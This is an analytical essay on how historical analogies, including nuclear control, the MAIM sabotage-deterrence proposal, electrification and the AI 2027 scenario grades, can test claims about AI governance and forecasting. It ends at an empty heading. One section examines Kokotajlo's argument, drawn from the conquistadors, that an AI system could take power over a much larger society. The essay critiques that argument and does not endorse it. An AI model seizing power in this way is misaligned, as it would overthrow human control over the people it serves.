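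Calculations like these could be wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo released three times the expected energy because scientists at Los Alamos had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Safety work can contain mistakes too, and a project that leaves it to the end has little time to find them. This supports Ord's conclusion independently of any concern about spies.

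Ord acknowledges that Soviet spying may have succeeded for unusual reasons. Many of the spies were communists who believed they were helping an ally and benefiting the world, and few wanted money. Germany and Japan seem to have learned little by spying. Ord still guesses that spying will remain very effective. He may well be right, but we cannot infer from one successful spying campaign how fast secrets usually leak.

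### The failure of international control

After building the bomb, the United States considered giving it up. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company, completed a plan for a United Nations authority that would own the raw materials for bombs and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain a great advantage if the system collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on transparency more than on immediate punishment, so it depended on Soviet cooperation.

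President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch made it harsher. The Soviet Union would lose its veto in atomic matters, and violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, which meant the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then withdraw, having given up very little. The Soviet Union replied with a plan for every country to destroy its atomic weapons within three months, when only the United States had any. In December 1946, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

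Zaidi and Dafoe draw two main conclusions. The first is that a shocking new technology can make radical proposals respectable, since governments had never discussed such strict international control of any other weapon. The second is that the failure had more than enough causes. Better negotiators would probably not have changed the result. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb Soviet facilities. Many American officials valued their monopoly and expected to stay ahead in any arms race. From August 1945, Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb.

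Boudreaux and colleagues, in another of the works that Hatz reviews, say the Soviet Union rejected the plan because its terms looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. This implies that a fairer offer might have had a better chance. Much of the evidence fits both this explanation and Zaidi and Dafoe's. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* complained that the plan let the United States go on making bombs through most of the process, but it could have printed that whether Stalin wanted better terms or had already decided to refuse. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet counterproposal, said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. This favours Zaidi and Dafoe's explanation, though it is only one man's recollection, and historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

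If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, the failure is very weak evidence about AI. It barely helps us choose between the claim that rivals can never agree on international control and the claim that they can when conditions are good. Conditions in 1946 were so bad that the probability of failure might be 0.99 under the first claim and 0.95 under the second. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.04, so someone who began at 50% for each claim would move to 51% for the first.

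The conditions under which agreement might have been possible are more informative. Zaidi and Dafoe think it might have happened if the two countries had been equal in nuclear and conventional power, if their interests had clashed less in Europe and Asia, or if their leaders had been far more worried about an arms race. Boudreaux and colleagues similarly argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. But that treaty let both of them keep their weapons, so its success does not show that equality would have saved the Baruch Plan.

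### What the comparison with AI can test

To see how scholars use this history, Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works, then checked their reference lists for more. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, concepts or institutions. Hatz excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing international law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. The remaining 43 works covered four problem areas: the early development and governance of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. A scholar who studied nuclear history and concluded that it offered no guidance for AI might well have made no recommendations and so been excluded, which means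 we cannot use the review to estimate how often the comparison is useless.

Hatz defends borrowing concepts, cautions and bold options from nuclear history even where AI differs, but researchers can use a concept to test a claim only after they derive a prediction from it. A bold option can refute a claim that something is impossible. For example, the United States officially proposed international control, which disproves the claim that a government with a monopoly on a powerful weapon would never consider giving it up.

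Cautions come closest to testing claims about what works, because somebody tried the policy and it failed. But the failure of 1946 counts against an AI treaty only if the same causes would recur. Hatz also argues, rightly, that it is valuable to learn why a nuclear policy would not suit AI. However, that lesson comes from knowledge of AI, and nuclear history hasn't tested it.

Critics of the comparison list many differences between AI and the bomb, and different ones affect each claim. Secrecy is harder for AI because private companies do much of the work and the research is more public and international. AI also advances quickly and already has great economic value, which gives many more organisations a reason to catch up with a leader. International control is harder because inspectors can't detect software as they can detect uranium, experts disagree about the danger, and there has been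 no AI equivalent of Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a country can retaliate after any attack, while there is no obvious point at which more AI stops helping.

Some differences between AI and the atomic bomb favour agreement on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe think that today's great powers know more about one another than the wartime allies did, and that their interests are less opposed. Other differences may be smaller than they look. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich disputes that nuclear technology had a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Governments had to negotiate that line, and most proliferation crises were about where it lay. Röhrlich also thinks it is too simple to say that Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The first international nuclear authority took more than a decade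 to create, and several people involved thought they could not stop the spread.

A single case also has what Zaidi and Dafoe call the *n* = 1 problem. One large shock might have changed the outcome, for example if Stalin had died in 1945. They therefore advise against using the outcome as the main evidence and prefer to study how decision-makers formed beliefs and responded to information. Writers who start from the outcome can draw almost opposite lessons from it. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Emery-Xu and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, revive the idea of international control because they think new technologies may require something just as ambitious.

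Even the individual decisions are open to dispute. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Roosevelt in 1944 to argue for telling the Soviet Union about the bomb. Ord writes that Bohr convinced the president, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe write that Bohr only thought he had, and that the meeting mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Zaidi and Dafoe's version is more plausible, because Roosevelt was known for not disagreeing with people to their faces. The two studies also differ on how much the official American report about the bomb, published in August 1945, helped the Soviet project, which printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Zaidi and Dafoe call the report especially helpful, while Ord thinks the Soviets already knew most of what it contained. Since two careful studies disagree even about a well-documented meeting, a researcher who wants to base a claim on that meeting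 should check the sources they used.

### Would the threat of sabotage deter a bid for AI dominance?

During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, and strategists hoped that this "mutual assured destruction" would keep either from attacking. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapted the idea to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) as "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. As Hatz summarises it, rivals would be able to attack one another's critical AI infrastructure, which could deter any of them from trying to dominate the others with superintelligence.

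Under MAIM, a country that makes a failed bid for AI dominance may lose only some data centres, rather than the cities it would lose by starting a nuclear war, so its leaders might decide that the bid is worth trying. MAIM also works only while AI projects stay vulnerable, which gives every country a reason to hide and protect its own.

MAIM works only if rivals are willing to attack, they detect the bid in time, and the government making it expects an attack and holds back. Countries have been attacking one another's nuclear programmes since the 1940s, and these attacks provide evidence about all three conditions.

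The best evidence is on willingness to attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Countries were more likely to strike when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and when the two had a history of violent conflict. These findings contradict the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers.

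FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Fox and colleagues reproduced the result for violent conflict in 2020, with the same estimate of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. Because they used the original data and code, this confirms the calculation but does not check how Fuhrmann and Kreps chose and classified the cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect could be modest or very large.

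These attacks happened in circumstances unlike those that MAIM describes. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which countries targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most attacks came during wars, as when the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water. Before the strikes on Iran, the political science site Good Authority counted only two peacetime strikes, Israel's attacks on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007. Iraq and Syria could do much less to retaliate than the United States or China could today. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before the first Chinese test in 1964, but never did.

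There is less reason to think that governments hold back when they expect an attack. Syria built its reactor in secret after seeing Iraq's bombed. Iraq responded to the raid on Osirak with a larger, secret programme. This fits the warning in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that a strike may stop a programme only temporarily and drive it underground.

Iran kept enriching uranium through years of sabotage and the killing of several of its scientists. Inkstick's *The long history of assassinating nuclear scientists* reports that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national programmes. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a wider war against it in February 2026. A supporter of MAIM could reply that Iran spent many years close to being able to build a bomb without building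 one, perhaps because it expected an attack if it did.

Successful deterrence is hard to find in this record because it leaves little evidence. If a government never started a programme because it feared an attack, there was no facility to bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps asked when countries attack. They could answer that with their data, but a list of attacks cannot show how often the threat of one worked.

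The closest great-power precedent is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, a hostile rival that was building its own bomb. Most American officials thought a Soviet bomb was still years away, so the case is better evidence that a country can miss a rival's progress until it is too late than that great powers are unwilling to use force against one another's programmes.

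AI projects may be even harder to monitor, since chips are not radioactive and much of the progress is in software. But the largest projects need many advanced chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. In a study that Hatz reviews, Baker argues that inspectors could monitor those chips well enough to make AI treaties about as verifiable as nuclear ones, if governments develop the methods in advance.

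Attacking data centres in a nuclear-armed country could also start a nuclear war. Supporters of MAIM can answer that rivals would begin with covert cyberattacks, which carry less risk of escalation. But a victim that mistakes an attack for an ordinary fault doesn't learn that continuing could bring more sabotage, so these safer attacks may also deter less. The best evidence for MAIM would be a government delaying or scaling down a large AI project because it expected a rival to sabotage it. If governments start burying or hiding their data centres instead, they probably believe the threat but have decided to go ahead anyway.

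## Comparing several historical analogies

A single historical case can mislead because of something peculiar to it, such as the communist sympathies of many Soviet atomic spies. Comparing AI with several cases reduces that danger, but only if the writer chooses the cases well and notices where they differ from AI. Leaders who rely on history in a hurry often choose poor cases and miss the differences.

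### How leaders choose analogies

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers debated whether to send large numbers of American troops to Vietnam. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) reconstructs the debate from interviews with senior officials and declassified documents, and argues that three analogies account for the advisers' choices. Munich stood for the mistake of giving in to Hitler in 1938. Korea was the war in which American troops had pushed back a communist invasion of the South. Dien Bien Phu was the 1954 battle in which Vietnamese communists had defeated the French.

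Leaders used these analogies to decide what kind of problem they faced, how much was at stake and what to do, and to judge whether each option would work and what could go wrong. The Korean War made Vietnam look like an invasion that American troops could stop. But China had entered that war when American forces approached its border, so the same analogy favoured escalating gradually, as Johnson did, over attacking North Vietnam with full force. George Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed sending troops, compared the plan with France's defeat in Vietnam, but his colleagues thought the United States was too different from France.

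Leaders might instead choose a policy first and then look for an analogy to defend it. If so, analogies should appear mainly in speeches. If Khong is right, they should also appear in private discussions before the decision and favour the option leaders later chose. Finding such analogies supports Khong, though not decisively, since an official can use an analogy in private just to win an argument.

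Duffy (2003), in *The Agent-Structure Co-Constitution and the Vietnam Commitment Decisions*, objects that Khong gives too much weight to individuals and too little to the structures around them. Khong (2002) had answered an earlier version of this criticism in *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options*, arguing that Duffy had failed to judge Khong's book by the outcomes it set out to explain. The reply has some force, because Cold War rivalry could explain why the United States fought in Vietnam but does less to explain why Johnson escalated gradually.

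Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, is more critical of politicians, arguing that since the attacks of 11 September 2001, leaders have increasingly used analogies to justify decisions instead of to reach them. The examples are convincing, but Mumford doesn't count cases, and the habit seems to be older. In 1956 the British prime minister Anthony Eden wrote to President Eisenhower that Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal resembled Hitler's early moves, hoping to win American support for military action.

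### Listing likenesses and differences

In their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*, the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May designed a method for hurried officials. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes the main steps. Officials list what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone proposes an analogy, they write down how the two situations are alike and how they differ. May advised them to keep discussing it until they could name at least three similarities and three differences. They should also put odds on the outcomes they expect and ask what new evidence would change their minds.

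The book's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy not to order the strike. They dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade as less useful. The case is weak evidence that the lists work, because Neustadt and May published their method 24 years later and Kennedy's advisers weren't following it. Also, anyone who already knows that a decision turned out well can easily find good reasoning behind it.

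Counting similarities and differences also doesn't show which ones matter. That depends on the claim, as with AI and the atomic bomb, so for each difference a researcher should ask whether it would prevent one of the steps that led to the outcome in the original case.

### Structured analogies

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) developed and tested a formal procedure for forecasting from analogies. Green and Armstrong suspected that people who forecast without such a procedure stop looking once they find a case that supports their view. They cite American officials who approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing it only with the British port of Milford Haven. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

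The procedure has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes where feasible. Unbiased experts, or experts with opposite biases, advise on it.
2. The administrator recruits at least five experts who are likely to know of similar situations.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
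4. Each expert lists likenesses and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes.
5. The administrator derives a forecast using a rule chosen beforehand, such as taking the outcome of the case that the expert rated most similar.

For example, one expert had to forecast how a hostile bid for a telephone company would end. The expert listed a bank takeover (rated 8 for similarity), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). They matched the bank takeover to the outcome in which the buyer succeeds at about its original price, so that outcome became the forecast.

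Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a strike threat by professional athletes and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. They disguised any conflict that experts might have recognised. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes.

| Method | Forecasts | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Experts without a procedure | 106 | 32% |
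| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| Structured analogies, one case only | 53 | 38% |
| Structured analogies, two or more cases | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more cases, and direct experience of the closest one | 23 | 60% |

Structured analogies did better than unaided experts in every conflict except the nurses' dispute, or seven of the eight. The gain was largest for the dam, where 92% of the forecasts were right, compared with 50% without the procedure. Experts with long experience of managing conflicts did not make more accurate forecasts, and neither did more confident experts. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, high-confidence forecasts in a related study of unaided experts were right 28% of the time, compared with 41% for low-confidence forecasts.

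The fixed rule also helped. In 22 cases, experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, and 25% of those forecasts were right. Applying the rule to the same analogies would have given 45% accuracy.

The advantage may be smaller than the table suggests. Green and Armstrong did not randomly assign experts to the two methods, and they put experts who could think of no analogy in the unaided group. Moving their 44 forecasts back to the group that received the analogy instructions lowers that group's accuracy to about 42%. When Green and Armstrong tried four other rules that pooled all the experts' analogies, accuracy was only 39% or 40%.

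*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) tested a simpler version in which the experts made the final forecasts themselves. It asked 55 experts to forecast the results of two policies in a European Union country, a laptop subsidy for students and internet-safety training for parents. Listing analogies improved accuracy by 8.4% over unaided judgement. The Delphi method, in which experts revise their forecasts after seeing anonymous feedback, improved it by 27%. A group of five who discussed their analogies face to face did best, improving accuracy by 54.4%. But that figure comes from one group on one evening, and Green and Armstrong found no benefit from collaboration.

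In Green and Armstrong's study, 49% of forecasts were right when the analogy came from an expert's own life or that of someone close. When it came from other people's accounts, the figure was 37%, not far above the 32% for unaided experts. This is the most discouraging result for AI, because people working on AI know precedents such as the electrification of factories only from other people's accounts. The eight conflicts also ended in decisions by a few people, whereas the spread of a technology depends on millions.

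### Comparing four technologies

Studies that compare AI with several technologies rarely produce forecasts that anyone could score. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report from the research organisation RAND, examines how governments and scientists managed nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people already want to copy them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had suggested an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, for instance, while others wanted the openness of the early internet. The four technologies also differ from one another in useful ways:

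| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (as of 1975) |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer concludes that the right model depends on how AI develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive and reliant on hardware that inspectors can track, international controls like those on nuclear technology may suit it. If it poses little risk, governments can leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer prefers the model of genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific bodies help researchers agree on rules. American export controls on encryption are a cautionary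 example, because they failed to stop algorithms and software from spreading.

The comparison cannot show which characteristic caused which result. Four yes-or-no characteristics can combine in 16 ways, and four technologies cover at most four of them. Encryption is the only one of the four technologies without controllable physical parts, but American free-speech law also protected people who published code, and companies wanted to sell encryption abroad. Any of these three factors could have caused the export controls on encryption to fail.

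Genetic engineering offers a better test because scientists tried more than once to pause research in the field. In the 1970s they stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed to resume the work with restrictions. In 2015 scientists called for a pause on making heritable changes to human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

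Vermeer notes that the later debate involved more people, more commercial interest, and ethical disagreements as well as safety questions. It is hard to say which of these mattered most. The two pauses also had to meet different standards, because a single defector was enough to make the second a failure, even though most scientists complied.

Vermeer infers from this history that a pause in AI research is unlikely to succeed unless people agree about the risks, and notes that developers ignored the pause proposed in 2023. But developers had already ignored it when Vermeer wrote, so it doesn't test the claim as a later event would. Vermeer ends by quoting Matthijs Maas: "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half".

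RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present-day decisions, held a workshop that combined historical cases with backcasting. Participants in backcasting describe a possible future and work backwards to the steps that would have to precede it. History can suggest steps they would otherwise overlook, and they can then watch for each step. However, a plausible path to an imagined future is not evidence that events will follow it.

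### Barnett's case against most AI risk analogies

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), the researcher Matthew Barnett objects more broadly that people compare AI to things like an alien species and then treat the comparison as an argument. He says this gives the false impression that somebody has a specific, credible model of how AI will behave.

Different analogies can lead to different conclusions about AI. Calling AI an alien species suggests strange and perhaps hostile motives. But developers train AI systems on human writing and reward the behaviour they want, which sounds more like breeding dogs, and most dogs are friendly. Neither comparison is much evidence about how an advanced AI system would behave, and a writer can pick whichever suits their conclusion.

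A defender of analogies could reply that people need them to explain unfamiliar ideas, a use Barnett accepts. They could also argue that nobody can think about a new technology without comparing it to something. Someone who dismisses the danger of AI because it is "just software" is also relying on an analogy, and stating a comparison openly makes it easier to criticise.

These replies defend analogies as a source of ideas, which doesn't answer most of Barnett's objection. An analogy becomes an argument only when the writer says which feature the two cases share and why that feature produced the outcome. Critics can then check whether AI has the feature. The comparison with dogs, for instance, depends on whether training gives an AI system the motives its developers intended, and researchers can study that without the analogy.

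### The conquistadors as an existence proof

Some analogies only need to show that something can happen. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) uses three conquests in this way. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Between 1507 and 1515, Afonso de Albuquerque seized a handful of ports that gave Portugal power over much of the Indian Ocean trade. Kokotajlo argues that a small force with somewhat better technology and strategy can sometimes take over a much larger society quickly, even if it knows little about that society at first. An AI system might therefore not need an overwhelming technological lead to take power.

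The most obvious objection is that smallpox contributed heavily to the conquests in the Americas. It killed a large share of the Aztecs during the war, and an epidemic had probably helped to start the Inca civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Afonso's victories help answer this objection because the peoples around the Indian Ocean already lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese. But Afonso captured ports rather than empires, so his victories are a weaker example of takeover.

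Cortés's local allies are another difficulty for the analogy. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside him, so his 500 men did not conquer Mexico alone. Kokotajlo can reasonably answer that recruiting allies is part of what makes a small force dangerous, and that an AI system could recruit people too. But that changes the claim, because the precedent then applies only to a society with deep divisions and factions willing to help an outsider they don't understand.

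The three men are also famous because they succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. The essay still refutes the claim that a small group with a modest advantage can never defeat a far larger society, but failures like this mean it can't be used to estimate how likely a takeover is. The essay gives much less support to the idea that an AI system could do the same, since the conquistadors could already ride, fight and bargain in person, and had ships bringing reinforcements.

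### Will AI spread as slowly as electricity?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing new methods from developing useful products, and both from the slower process in which people adopt the products and organisations change to suit them. AI methods can therefore improve rapidly while the economy changes slowly.

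Their best-known precedent is the electric factory. Owners who replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which required new skills. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly another two decades to supply half.

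Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) uses three industrial revolutions to study which countries gain from new technology. Ding argues that spreading general-purpose technologies widely, which depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers, matters more to a country's rise than dominating the most important new industries, as a rival theory holds. In the second industrial revolution, Germany was ahead in the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy because its manufacturers spread machine tools and standard parts widely.

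Japan is Ding's most informative case. By the 1980s it led in consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry, so the theory of dominant industries implied that it would overtake the United States. It never did, which Ding attributes to computers spreading more widely through the American economy. But with only three cases over two centuries, many other explanations remain possible, including Japan's financial crash.

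Others expect a much faster break. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI systems take over the research that improves AI, and progress accelerates within months. Scott Alexander and the AI 2027 team replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which argues, among other things, that people can start using AI at work without waiting for their employers to reorganise.

Neustadt and May's lists of likenesses and differences help to locate the disagreement. Like electricity, AI has uses in almost every industry, requires new skills, and is most valuable to organisations that rearrange their work around it. It differs in that it runs on phones and computers people already own, one improved model can reach every user in a day, and it may do some of the reorganising itself. The last difference matters most, because the slow part of electrification was working out how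 to reorganise factories, which people had to do themselves.

The two views make different predictions:

| | Slow diffusion | Fast break |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Many people try AI early, but organisations take decades to rely on it for their most important work | AI takes over whole jobs within a few years, beginning with AI research |
| Productivity | Growth rises modestly after a long delay | Growth rises far above historical rates, perhaps to 30% a year or more |
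| National advantage | Over decades, the country that spreads AI most widely gains most | Within months or a few years, the country with the first self-improving AI gains most |

Use of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) has grown quickly. In a national survey, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it in August 2025, up from about 45% a year earlier. Three years after the first mass-market products, the figure was about 20% for personal computers and 30% for the internet. But estimates depend on the method. Microsoft, working mainly from data on the use of its own products, estimated that 28% of working-age Americans used AI in the second half of 2025.

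The economic effect was much smaller. In August 2025, American workers spent about 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them time equal to 1.6% of all working hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that this could have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, or about half a percentage point a year. Their estimate assumes that workers judged their savings correctly and used the saved time to produce more.

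Two studies give reasons to doubt both assumptions. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but the economists found no measurable change in earnings or recorded hours. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms were using AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

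Narayanan and Kapoor's account predicts widespread but light use with small gains. People who expect a fast break should have predicted roughly the same for this period, because they place the break after AI can do research by itself. If gains this small had a 90% chance under slow diffusion and a 70% chance under a fast break, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3, and someone who began at even odds should now give slow diffusion 56%. The user figures barely change this estimate, since both sides expected many people to try AI early.

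There is even less evidence on national advantage. American companies build most of the leading models, but Microsoft ranked the United States 24th in the share of working-age people who use AI, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 64%. If Ding is right, that should worry Americans more than losing a few months' lead in research. But the share of people who use AI is a poor measure of how well a country's firms use it, and his theory is about growth over decades.

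Data on hours worked and output should distinguish the comparison with electricity from the prediction of a fast break sooner than user counts will. The surveys mostly describe people using AI as an assistant, but a company could transform its output without adding users by switching to systems that work alone for days. American labour productivity grew by a little under 3% a year in the long boom after the Second World War. Several years of growth above 5% would be strong evidence against the comparison with electricity. People who expect a fast break need to name a year by which growth should have reached that level. Otherwise, they can explain away every disappointing figure by postponing the predicted break.

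## Grading detailed scenarios as events unfold

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows a fictional leading AI company to the end of 2027. It includes figures for benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and much else. In the story, AI takes over the company's coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group has graded the scenario several times since, and so have other people, some of whom reached very different conclusions.

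### The pace multiplier

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a four-step method. A forecaster writes a detailed, dated scenario of the future, then waits. Once some of the dates have passed, she checks whether events are roughly following the scenario. If they are, she estimates how fast they are moving compared with the scenario and shifts the remaining dates to match.

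The pace multiplier is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. Suppose a scenario has a test score rising by 20 points in ten months, and the real score rises by 13 in that time. The multiplier is 13/20, or 0.65. If everything continues at that pace, an event the scenario places *m* months after publication will happen after *m*/0.65 months. If the scenario was published in April 2025, an event it predicted for December 2027, 32 months later, would happen after about 49 months, in May 2029.

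Small changes in the multiplier move the dates a long way. The AI Futures Project has published every multiplier in this table at some point in 2026, as a grade for AI 2027 or as one end of a range:

| Pace multiplier | Coding automated (January 2027 in the scenario) | Superintelligence (December 2027 in the scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | May 2029 |
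| 0.75 | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 0.90 | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The calculation assumes that the pace never changes. If progress ran at 0.65 of the scenario's pace for the first ten months, it covered 6.5 months of the scenario and left 25.5 to go. If it then sped up to match the scenario, superintelligence would arrive after 35.5 months instead of 49. If it slowed to 0.5, superintelligence would arrive after 61 months. The AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and used a separate model to adjust for this. After the adjustment, the period between automated coding and superintelligence ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, instead of from late 2027 to mid-2029.

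### The first grades

In February 2026 the group estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Progress had been surprisingly slow on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real software bugs. In the scenario the best score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Forecasters in a separate survey had also been too optimistic about this test. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, compared with the predicted $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on schedule, though the group was unsure about the size of the largest training run.

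The 65% is an average across categories such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power, and it could range from 58% to 66% depending on the type of average. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. For example, if those seven had an average pace of 1.0 and the other eight, two in each of four categories, had an average of 0.53, the mean of the fifteen predictions would be 0.75, but the mean of the five categories would be 0.62. The group preferred to average by category because most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. That reason is sensible, and the choice also gave the group's scenario the lower grade.

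The grade for a single item could depend just as much on the method. One item was the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a typical forecast from the group's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on a graph the group had published with the scenario. The graph contained an error, but it was what readers saw, so a grader could defend using either its curve or the model's forecast.

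The lowest grade was for how much AI was speeding up research on AI software, which forecasters call uplift. The group graded this at 17%, and an essay on the blog Second Thoughts reported that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied in the comments that the number meant something else, and the blogger corrected the essay. They had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the story, in April 2025. In an invented example, the scenario has AI's contribution rising from 10% to 22%, but later evidence shows that it rose from 0% to 12%. The gain is 12 percentage points in both cases. Measured from the scenario's starting point, though, the rise is only from 10% to 12%, which is 2 of the 12 predicted points, or 17%.

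That misreading was minor compared with the reaction in November 2025, when news spread that Kokotajlo had moved his forecasts later. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticised the scenario from the start, took this as a refutation in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* and wrote that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, also complained publicly.

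Marcus was right that events will almost certainly not follow a detailed story exactly. But a change in an author's forecast is not a failed prediction, and the dates for the scenario's 2027 events had not yet arrived. The authors had also never treated 2027 as their best guess for everything. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the date by which he gave it a 50% chance, was 2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, which the scenario places in March 2027, was 2030. If that means the middle of 2030, Lifland expected 23 months of the story to take 62 months, which is 37% of the scenario's pace. A grade of 65% therefore meant that progress was slower than in the scenario but much faster than Lifland had expected.

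By spring the forecasts had moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define an automated coder as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their reasons included the 65% grade and faster progress on coding tasks.

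### The August grades

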